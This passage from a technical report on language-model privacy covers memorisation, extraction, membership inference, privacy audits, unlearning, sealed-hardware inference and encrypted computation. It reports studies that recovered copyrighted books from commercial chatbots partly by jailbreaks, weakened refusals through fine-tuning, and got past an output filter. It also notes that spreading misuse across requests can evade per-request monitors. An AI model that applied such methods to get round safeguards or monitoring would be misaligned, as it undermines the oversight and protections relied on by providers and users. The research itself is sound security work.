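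The tester usually has the model pick the most likely token at each step, so each passage gets a single yes or no. This misses some memorised text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example in which Llama 1 13B, an open model, was tested on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Picking the most likely tokens produced a slightly altered version of the passage, which the standard test does not count as memorised. With some randomness in the choice of tokens, the model would produce the exact passage about one time in seven.

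A near-verbatim version of the test also accepts continuations that can be turned into the original by inserting, deleting or replacing a few tokens (a small edit distance). Three close continuations of the *Gatsby* passage had a combined probability of 36%, compared with 14% for the exact one. For OLMo 2 32B, another open model, 2.57% of Wikipedia passages were extractable under the near-verbatim test, compared with 1.42% for exact matches. The 2.57% figure is a lower bound because the software checks only the most likely variants of each passage. A 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with up to two replaced tokens.

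### A baseline from unseen text

A model can also complete a passage correctly because the passage is predictable. Clinical notes, for example, are full of stock phrases, and any good model will follow "no known drug" with "allergies". In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that testers need a baseline from text that the model can't have memorised. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended.

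| Length of the continuation | Exact matches, training text | Baseline from unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With ten tokens, the baseline is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate, so counting every match as memorisation would overstate the problem. With 50 tokens, the baseline almost disappears. The model completed only one supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

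The same comparison can support a claim about a single text. Suppose the hospital holds back 999 notes at random before training and accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm. It computes how likely the model is to produce the ending of each held-back note, and takes the tenth-highest probability as its threshold. A note the model never saw is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10 in 1,000 chance of beating the threshold. If a training note beats the threshold, the hospital has good evidence that the model memorised that note.

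This works only if the unseen texts resemble the training texts in every other way. Articles from after the training cutoff mention new people and events, which could make them harder to predict and the baseline too low. A random selection of notes avoids this, but clinicians often copy text from one note to the next, so the hospital should hold back all of a patient's notes together. Otherwise the model may have trained on much of the text in a held-back note, which raises the threshold and hides real leaks. A note that falls below the threshold may still be memorised, because the test limits only false alarms.

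Cooper's paper criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* for skipping the baseline. The study reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, but it counted matches as short as five words and drew them from generated text about 100 times as long as the book. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, of hundreds of words, are real.

A model may also be very unlikely to output some of the text it has memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, with a later book by the same author. By this comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book. But an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of it word for word. The least likely memorised passages would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to extract.

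### Books in four commercial systems

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting their training data. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, reported how well those safeguards had worked the previous summer. They tried to recover thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. To avoid counting coincidences, they counted only near-exact runs of at least 100 words that appeared in the book's order. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

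| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest run, in words | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | yes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them in copyright. Most other attempts recovered 10% or less of a book, although the 4% that GPT-4.1 reproduced came to about 3,200 words. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and recovered nothing.

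The table doesn't rank the systems by risk, because the settings differed between systems and each figure comes from a single run. GPT-4.1's figure is low because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so it may have memorised the rest. The four models are well behind today's, and the study provides no evidence about their successors.

The books were also favourable targets, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, and famous books probably appear many times in web data. A model is much less likely to reproduce a clinical note in full if the note appears only once in its training data. The hospital can't rely on this lower risk for text that recurs, such as a summary copied into forty notes about the same patient.

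### Membership inference

If the hospital fine-tuned its model on notes from an HIV clinic, anyone who learns that a patient's note was in the training data also learns the patient's diagnosis.

The strongest membership inference attacks use reference models, which the attacker trains in the same way as the target model, each on a random half of a pool of texts. Any given text is therefore in the training data of about half the reference models. The attacker measures how well each one predicts the text, which gives one range of results for models trained on it and another for the rest. The attacker then checks which range the target model's result fits better.

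Training reference models takes a lot of compute, so earlier studies of large models mostly used weaker attacks, which often did little better than guessing. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on over 20 billion tokens of web text. The researchers measured success by the area under the curve, the same ranking score that Marek and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.5.

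The attack did clearly better than guessing, but its score stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. It scored 0.699 against a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 against the largest, with no steady trend in between. These models were trained on each text once. When a model with 140 million parameters was trained on its data ten times, the score rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Fine-tuning often involves several passes over a small dataset, so the lower scores give the hospital little reassurance.

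A low average can also hide a high risk for a few people. Suppose an attack identifies 100 of a hospital's 10,000 training notes with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Its score is

$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505,$$

which looks harmless, although the attacker knows for certain that those 100 notes were in the training set. They may well be the most unusual notes, and so the most sensitive. Security researchers therefore also report how many training texts an attack finds when it may wrongly flag only 1% or 0.1% of unseen ones. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, want evaluators to stop relying on averages, though their case rests on a review of other studies and not on new experiments.

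Hayes and colleagues tested an attack that flags texts as likely training data. Of the 1,000 texts that it flagged most confidently, 713 were in the training data, and the researchers found no group of texts that it could identify with certainty. Longer texts and texts seen late in training were easier to detect, but the result for a particular text often changed when the researchers retrained the model on the data in a different random order.

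They also found no link between membership inference and extraction. Extracting even the easiest of those 713 texts would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model that passes the 50-token test can therefore still reveal whose notes it was trained on.

### Planted examples and the gap between two bounds

An auditor can measure leakage more precisely by planting examples, called canaries, in the training data. The auditor writes two sets of similar texts, adds only one set to the data and tests whether an attack on the trained model can tell them apart. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used a language model to write unusual but readable emails, with 3,000 in each set. Because the canaries are invented, the auditor can inspect them freely. The auditor can also plant several copies of each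 to measure the leakage of a secret that several records share.

Differential privacy connects the result to $\varepsilon$. If an attack correctly flags a share $t$ of the planted examples and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, note that any differentially private procedure must satisfy $t \le e^{\varepsilon} f + \delta$. Rearranging gives a lower bound:

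$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{t-\delta}{f}.$$

The true leakage lies between the upper limit set by the proof and the lower limit found by the audit.

*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, 2025) describes an audit of a small Qwen model trained without privacy protection. The audit correctly identified 49.6% of the canaries in the training data and wrongly flagged 1% of those left out. Ignoring sampling error, this gives $\varepsilon \ge \ln 49.6 \approx 3.9$, although no finite $\varepsilon$ applied to the model. The same method gave a lower bound of about 1 for a model with a proven $\varepsilon$ of 4.

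The gap between 1 and 4 may come from a loose bound in the proof or from a weak attack, so it doesn't show that the model is safer than proven. *UniAud* (2025) gives some idea of how much the attack matters. For a proven $\varepsilon$ of 4, it reports that earlier audits measured about 1.3 when the auditor saw only the model's outputs and about 2.2 when the auditor could look inside the model. The number of canaries also limits the result. If an attack finds every planted example and wrongly flags none of 3,000 others, the false alarm rate could still be about 0.1%, so the formula can't establish an $\varepsilon$ above about 6.9.

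If the lower bound is higher than the proven upper bound, the fault is often in the code. Cebere and colleagues ran privacy software on pairs of datasets that differed by one record, kept the random numbers the same, and checked whether the program's internal steps differed more than its proof allowed. They found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. The proof may also cover a different change to the data from the one the auditor tests. *Beyond Membership* (2025) reports tests that swapped one record for another and found leakage above the limit proven for adding or removing a record. A swap can shift the sum of clipped gradients by twice as much.

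Mitchell and colleagues extended their audit to synthetic text. They trained a second model on the synthetic text and checked whether it assigned the planted emails a higher probability than the others. When the original model had no privacy protection, an attacker who saw only the synthetic text could often tell which emails had been in its training data.

### What a deletion certificate promises

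The surest way to delete a note is to retrain the model without it. This is impractical for pre-training, but the hospital used its notes only for fine-tuning. It can repeat the fine-tuning from the provider's original model on the remaining notes, which removes the deleted note completely as long as the original model wasn't trained on it. The hospital can also split its notes into shards and train a separate model on each, as in the defences against poisoning. Each deletion then requires retraining only one model, but each model learns from less data.

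Certified unlearning aims for nearly the same result with less work. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full dataset, $D_f$ the items to forget and $D_r$ the rest. A deletion procedure $U$ is certified if there is some reference procedure $\bar A$, which sees only $D_r$, such that for every choice of $D_f$ and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\bar A(D_r) \in S] + \delta,$$

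and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, nobody can distinguish the cleaned model from one that never saw the deleted items.

The definition doesn't require the cleaned model to perform well, so a procedure that discards the model and returns random weights satisfies it perfectly. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) warns against relying on such a certificate without checking the cleaned model's performance. It also proves that a deletion method certified for every possible training procedure can't do better than retraining.

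*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) similarly argues that an unlearning method whose certificate holds for any starting model cannot always produce a good model in fewer steps than the fastest possible retraining. Such a method would also have to work from random weights. Starting from random weights is retraining, so the method would be faster than the fastest possible retraining, which is a contradiction.

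Most certified methods avoid this problem by assuming that the model's error is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. Neural networks don't meet that assumption. A few recent methods do without it, but researchers have tested them on small models. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) states that existing guarantees don't carry over to language models in which training can change every weight.

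### Approximate deletion

In practice, developers try to delete training data from language models with methods that are not proven to remove it. They may train the model to do worse on the unwanted text, train it further on the text they want to keep, or alternate between the two. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) finds that the result of such methods depends on the path the original training took, so a method that works on one model may not work on another trained on the same data.

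In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tested several deletion methods by repeatedly training a model, deleting part of its training data and guessing from the resulting model which part they had deleted. They used a small image classifier and a small language model trained on Shakespeare's text. A high lower bound on $\varepsilon$ means that a method deleted the data poorly.

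| Deletion method | Image classifier | Shakespeare model |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the remaining data | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Training to do worse on the deleted data | 79.5 | 0.2 |
| Correction based on the curvature of the error | 142.5 | 4.2 |
| Certified methods | very low | not tested |

The curvature method's certificate assumes a convex loss. The image classifier violates that assumption, and the method did worst on it. The figures are for deleting thousands of images at once, so they aren't comparable with an $\varepsilon$ for one record.

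The low results are less informative than the high ones. The audit scored one certified method at about zero even with settings that allowed an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000, which suggests that the audit was weak. On simple problems, the audit's bound levelled off near 10 even where the certificate allowed 100 or more.

### How deleted text comes back

Deleted knowledge can return by accident when a developer compresses the model to make it cheaper to run. The usual method, quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a few values (sixteen with four bits). If deletion moves a weight from 0.031 to 0.034, and the nearest available value to both is 0.03, the rounded weight is the same as if the deletion had never happened. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that deletion methods designed to preserve a model's general ability often make changes too small to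 survive four-bit rounding. Eight-bit rounding keeps more of these changes.

Newer deletion methods withstand compression better, though not always. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its own method on news articles and books. After four-bit compression, scores for the deleted news rose from 1.1 to 5.8 for verbatim memory and from 19.4 to 28.8 for knowledge of its content. Neither score rose for books. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of deleted material after four-bit or eight-bit compression, but the four-bit version lost some general ability.

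Further training can also restore what a developer removed. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models quickly recovered knowledge after deletion with three common methods when the researchers fine-tuned them on it again. Any model can learn a text by training on it, so the fair comparison is with a model retrained without the text. The paper's own method resisted recovery better than these three, but not as well as the retrained model.

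The hospital should at least test the compressed version that it will run, although passing these tests doesn't prove that a deletion worked. It should also check unrelated notes, as *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends for models that handle images as well as text, because compression can change answers for reasons unrelated to the deleted material.

### Hiding text without deleting it

An output filter compares the model's answer with a list of protected texts and blocks any match. It is quick to add and easy to update, and it may be enough when the only concern is word-for-word copying through a service the provider controls. But the weights still contain the text. Ahmed and colleagues encountered such a filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes returned an empty answer instead of copyrighted text, and they still recovered most of a book.

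Refusal training leaves memorised text in place too. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers weakened ChatGPT's refusals by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's public service, then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles it had memorised in earlier training.

A filter is especially problematic when a patient wants a note erased, because it needs a copy or fingerprint of the note to recognise it. The hospital would have to keep some form of the data it had promised to delete. A blocked answer could also confirm to an outsider that the note exists.

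Deletion is much simpler if the hospital keeps facts about patients in the record store rather than in the training data. Once staff delete a note from the store and any copies from the search index, the software can no longer put it in a prompt.

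## Running models inside sealed hardware

After the hospital deletes a note from its record store, the model's provider may still have a copy, because every prompt that used the note went through the provider's servers. The hospital usually relies on a contract in which the provider promises not to keep prompts.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request, and that its staff can't review them. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

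The provider's software still reads every prompt under such a contract. The hospital can't see what happens to the text afterwards, so it has to trust the provider to honour the contract and keep intruders out. The provider may also have to hand over any stored text in a lawsuit. In a copyright suit brought by the *New York Times*, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

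### Two million planted secrets

In 2026 the security company Dragos tested how private prompts were. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the company sent two million prompts containing canary tokens (planted secrets). *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the tokens as unique web links and credentials, including access keys for Amazon's cloud service. If someone used a token, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read.

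Dragos found that attackers had broken into three companies that run models for other businesses. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. The provider had rejected some of those requests before any model ran, so the attackers were probably copying traffic as it arrived.

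A promise not to store prompts does not protect against that kind of theft, and some of the stolen requests were marked for zero retention. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes Moore as saying, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

Other leaks happened without a break-in. Resellers on one marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected their customers' prompts. Systems at a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the links in more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models. They opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests marked for zero retention or no data collection.

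Security software may open links automatically, so an opened link doesn't prove that anyone kept the prompt. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the Chinese AI company MiniMax said on 24 November that its monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and opened some of them. The affected requests included some marked for zero retention. But in another case, someone posted a planted link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt containing it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

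The method would have missed any intruder who copied prompts without using the bait keys, so there may well have been more than three breaches.

Many customers reach these companies through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes each request to one of many providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company dropped three providers and stopped listing 125 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) as eligible for zero-retention requests. Some of the 125 were removed as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of proven failures. The tests found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

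### One request through a sealed system

A trusted execution environment is meant to stop the provider from reading prompts at all, whatever its contract says. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last updated in October 2026, describes a system that can summarise a user's unread messages. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without showing whose it is.
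2. It connects to Meta through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Meta.
3. Meta's software assigns the request to a sealed machine without knowing who sent it.
4. The machine sends a signed report of the software it is running, which is called remote attestation. The phone checks the signature and compares the report with a public log held by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.
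5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the messages with a temporary key that only it and the sealed machine hold.
6. The machine decrypts the messages in isolated memory, runs the model, and returns an encrypted summary. It keeps nothing after the session.

The processor signs the report. Each AMD chip in Meta's system contains a unique secret, which it combines with the version numbers of its own low-level software to make a signing key, so a chip running an outdated version can't make the key for a current one. When the sealed program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint $h$ of the program's contents in memory and signs it. The phone continues only if the signature is valid and $h$ is in the public log.

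While the program runs, the processor encrypts its main memory with a key that the rest of the server never receives. The model runs on a graphics processor (GPU) from NVIDIA, which must produce its own signed report before the sealed program will send it anything. Data then travels between the two chips through an encrypted channel.

Running a model inside sealed hardware adds little to the running time. Chrapek and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4 to 8% lower throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. A provider would need about 4 to 9% more chips to serve the same traffic.

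However, the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, and when a model is too large for one chip, data crosses the links between chips unencrypted. Meta says these links are very fast and that nobody yet sells equipment for intercepting them. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links.

### Public logs and anonymous requests

A valid signature shows which software is running, but that software could secretly copy prompts. Meta, for instance, could write a version that does this and use it only for one journalist's requests. The chip would sign an accurate report of that version, and a phone that checked only the signature would accept the report.

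The public log makes this hard to do in secret. A phone refuses any software whose fingerprint isn't in the log, so Meta would have to add the malicious version where researchers could find it. The log doesn't stop a company from publishing bad software, and it is useful only if someone examines its entries.

Anonymous routing deals with a different risk. Suppose an attacker has compromised one machine in a fleet of 1,000. If Meta's software knew who was asking, an insider could send all of the journalist's requests to that machine. With anonymous requests assigned at random, each session has a 0.1% chance of landing there, and the chance that at least one of 100 sessions does is

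$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%.$$

An attacker would have to compromise the whole fleet to be sure of reading a particular person's requests. This protection fails if the relay's operator and Meta share what they know, because the operator can see the phone's address.

A hospital's requests are harder to anonymize than a WhatsApp user's, because a provider normally bills business customers for their requests and so knows which customer sent each one. Unless the provider separates billing from routing, an insider could direct all of the hospital's traffic to one machine.

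### What outsiders can inspect

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024, at first only on its own chips in its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the 2026 extension to Google's data centres, where the system uses Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. Apple devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

| System | Chips | What outsiders can examine | Whom users must trust |
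|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's own data centres | Apple | published software | Apple, as both chipmaker and operator |
| Apple on Google Cloud | Intel, NVIDIA, Google | published software, and live machines in a research mode | Apple for the software, the other three for the hardware |
| Meta's Private Processing | AMD, NVIDIA | software fingerprints in a log outside Meta, and reports in the app | Meta for the software, the two chipmakers, and the relay's operator |

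When Apple announced the extension, it had committed to publishing the software and giving researchers access to live machines but had not yet done either, and it planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Apple's design relies on the chips' isolation, but it also treats the software outside the sealed program as a possible source of data leaks and holds it to the same rules on publication and staff access.

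Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models mainly on chips that Google designed. As with Apple's own data centres, users have to trust one company both to design the hardware and to operate it.

According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. In a job advertisement, OpenAI describes the aim as keeping users' data private "even from OpenAI" and mentions sealed hardware and end-to-end encryption. The hospital would still have to take the company's word unless the hospital's own software could check a signed report against software that outsiders had examined.

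*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that none of these systems offers a guarantee like end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message. In a sealed system, a third machine has to decrypt the message. Meta accepts that its system depends on different technology and needs different guarantees, and presents it as an option for tasks too demanding for a phone.

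### When the sealed software is at fault

The providers that OpenRouter dropped apparently included Phala, which sells only sealed inference. Miller reports that the attackers breached a server running in a bypass mode for developers and also got through a monitoring dashboard outside the sealed environment. Miller thinks the hardware would have prevented the theft if Phala had used it properly.

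Attackers also exploited a flaw inside the sealed environment of another provider, NEAR AI. The company ran its models with SGLang, an open-source program with a control function that updates a model's weights. That function can run code, so operators are supposed to protect it with a password, but NEAR AI hadn't set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, let outsiders reach the control functions.

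The sealed hardware kept other programs on the server out, so Miller is right only in a narrow sense to present this as a case in which it worked. The attacker's code was running inside the hardware, and NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on 8 November the intruder could have observed requests on the affected server, including those in confidential mode. A fingerprint taken at start-up can't reveal code that arrives later, so a customer who checked it would have seen nothing wrong.

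Miller also describes a weakness in Venice, a reseller of sealed inference. Its customers encrypt their prompts, but the key for encrypting the answer is sent outside that encryption, and Venice's server rewrites that key on every request. An insider could substitute their own key and read the answers.

These systems are open to inspection, but few people have inspected them thoroughly. Volunteers at teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had noticed by August that the control functions had no password. They missed the route that could run code and the flaw that let outsiders in. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed the problem at Venice. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, which zkSecurity carried out in 2025.

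A paid review by the security firm Trail of Bits found subtler faults in Meta's system. The sealed machine loaded some settings after the chip had taken its fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to load other code without changing the signed report. Meta restricted what the settings may contain. Nothing in a report proved it was new, either, so an attacker who had broken into one machine could have reused its report later. Meta fixed this by tying each report to a random value from the phone's connection.

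### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could bypass the hardware's protections. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data. The chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could use repeated patterns to recover secret keys, including keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with a signing key can make an ordinary machine pass for a sealed one.

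Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside the threat model for these products. That limit is reasonable for a customer mainly worried about software intruders, but the hospital wants protection from the company that runs the servers, whose staff can open the cases. The industry definition that Meta quotes says a trusted execution environment should keep out anyone with physical access, though Meta adds that the actual guarantees depend on each chipmaker's threat model.

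The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports another attack in which someone who controls the server uses a device on the memory connection to feed old encrypted data back to the processor. AMD's technology blocks the server's control software from doing this, but the device bypasses that protection.

A third problem is that attestation doesn't establish where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showing that a customer can check a genuine server's attestation report and still encrypt data to a compromised machine elsewhere. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. They named Meta's Private Processing among the affected systems.

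Apple's extension to Google Cloud includes two measures relevant to these attacks. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the fleet, and it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for the components that could leak user data. With both in place, a single stolen signing key should not be enough to get a fake machine accepted. The measures would protect less against someone who tampered with a machine already in the ledger.

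### Sizes and timings

Encryption hides a message's content but not its length or timing. If a service sends each token of an answer in its own packet, someone watching the network can estimate the tokens' lengths from the packet sizes. The sequence of lengths can then narrow down the answer's subject.

Encrypted traffic between machines inside a sealed system can also reveal information. Suppose one model sorts each message as "urgent" or "routine", and urgent messages trigger a longer exchange with a second model. Someone watching the encrypted traffic could tell which messages were urgent. Meta says it designed its system to hide the size of the traffic to and from classification models for this reason. The usual remedy is to pad every message to a standard length, which increases traffic.

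Timing leaks are harder to remove. AMD excludes some of them from its guarantee, such as those that let one program work out what another is doing by timing its own access to the processor's shared fast memory. Meta says careful software design can address such leaks in some cases. The security firm NCC Group found a timing leak in Google's Private AI Compute, in the relay that hides users' addresses. Google rated the risk low because so many people use the relay at once that their traffic is hard to separate.

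Sealed hardware also doesn't prevent the timing leak from reusing cached computation across customers. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents it, but slows answers to prompts that begin the same way as another customer's.

### Monitoring for misuse

If the provider can't read prompts, its staff can't search them for signs of misuse. An automated classifier can run inside the sealed machine and block harmful requests one at a time. Attacks spread over several requests are harder to catch because each request looks harmless alone. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

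Anthropic called its 30-day retention rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", Axios reported. The company expected the rule to be unpopular with customers used to zero retention, and thought it might lose business to competitors that didn't adopt a similar rule.

OpenAI took another approach in August 2026, when it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it says can look for misuse across several interactions without breaking its zero-retention promise. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI's Tetali argues more generally that encryption, sealed hardware and attestation can support strong safeguards and strong privacy at once. This is plausible for the computing itself, since sealed hardware can run a misuse classifier as easily as a chatbot.

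It is less clear what should happen after the classifier raises an alarm. If the sealed program releases the conversation, someone at the provider will read it. At the refusal rate of Anthropic's final classifier design, a hospital that sent 10,000 prompts a day could expect a reviewer to read about five. If the program releases only a yes or no, the prompts stay private, but nobody at the provider can check whether the alarm was false.

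Monitoring across conversations also conflicts with two of the protections described above. The monitor must link requests from the same person, which anonymous routing is designed to prevent, and it must keep information from one request to the next, which Apple and Meta both prohibit on their sealed machines. A sealed monitor could store an encrypted summary under a pseudonym, but that would create a record of past use that an intruder could steal. The hospital would give up less anonymity than a WhatsApp user, because its provider already knows which requests come from the hospital, but the stored summaries could still contain facts about its patients.

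## Running models on encrypted prompts

A sealed machine still decrypts the prompt before it runs the model. Two slower methods let a provider run a model without any of its machines holding the readable prompt. Fully homomorphic encryption lets one server compute on encrypted data. Secure multiparty computation splits the data into shares held by several servers, and a single share reveals nothing about the data.

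### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

A toy scheme shows how a server can do arithmetic on numbers it can't read. The hospital picks a secret key, here 847,213. To encrypt a number from 0 to 99, it adds a random multiple of 100, called noise, and then a random multiple of the key. To decrypt a result, it divides the result by the key and reads the last two digits of the remainder. Suppose the hospital sends the server an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 4.

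| | What the server holds | Remainder after dividing by the key | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 34,735,936 | 203 | 03 |
| Second number | 56,763,775 | 504 | 04 |
| Sum | 91,499,711 | 707 | 07 |
| Product | 1,971,742,855,518,400 | 102,312 | 12 |

The server gets the last two rows by ordinary addition and multiplication, without the key.

Multiplication makes the noise grow quickly. If the server multiplies the product by the encrypted 3 again, the remainder should be 102,312 × 203 = 20,769,336. This exceeds the key, so dividing by the key leaves 436,224 instead, and the hospital gets 24 instead of the correct answer, 36.

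Real schemes are far harder to break than this toy, but they have a similar limit. Most work on language models uses the CKKS scheme, which does approximate arithmetic on decimals. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) explain in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* that each encrypted value in CKKS can go through only a limited number of successive multiplications. To continue past that limit, the server has to refresh the value by bootstrapping, a very slow procedure that doesn't decrypt it.

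### Matrix products and nonlinear steps

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of matrix products, which multiply numbers by weights and add the results. CKKS packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted list. The server can add two lists, multiply them entry by entry, or rotate a list so that its entries change places. These operations are enough for a matrix product. In the smallest case,

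$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ d \end{pmatrix}\odot\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} b \\ c \end{pmatrix}\odot\begin{pmatrix} y \\ x \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication and the last list is the first one rotated. A larger matrix needs more terms, but no term needs more than one multiplication, so the whole product uses only one step of the budget.

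The nonlinear steps use much more of it. One of them, softmax, turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

CKKS has no exponential or division operation, so the server has to approximate both with additions and multiplications. Lim and colleagues give the approximation $e^x \approx (1 + x/2^k)^{2^k}$ with $k$ equal to 7 or 8, which takes seven or eight squarings in a row. For division, the server can start with a rough guess $r$ for $1/a$ and repeatedly replace it with $r(2 - ar)$. For $1/4$, a guess of 0.2 becomes 0.24 after one round and 0.2496 after two. Each round uses two more steps of the budget.

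These approximations are accurate only within a chosen range, and a wider range requires more multiplications. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the ranges on ordinary text and widened them by a factor of 1.2. They acknowledge that sample text can't guarantee that every prompt will stay within these ranges.

### Where the time goes

According to Lim and colleagues, bootstrapping is often the step that takes the most computation. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) reports that a simple encrypted version of GPT-2 small needed 11,751 bootstraps and 79 minutes to generate one token. Packing the data better, skipping unnecessary work, storing encrypted results from earlier tokens and running bootstraps in parallel cut this to 1,072 bootstraps and 9 minutes.

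Fan and colleagues found that matrix products were a different bottleneck in Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In their baseline version, one of the model's 32 layers took 59 seconds, of which matrix products took 45 and nonlinear steps 5. Matrix products use little of the multiplication budget, but the model does a great many of them. Nearly two-thirds of the matrix-product time was spent converting the model's weights into a form that CKKS can multiply. Fan and colleagues rearranged the data so that the server could reuse converted weights, which cut the time to process a 128-token prompt on one H100 chip to 366 seconds, from 1,652 with the older arrangement.

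*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds to read a prompt of the same length on one H100, using software that plans the work automatically. Eight H100s took 25.3 seconds, which is less than four times as fast, partly because the chips have to exchange data. These times cover only reading the prompt, and each further token of the answer takes more computation.

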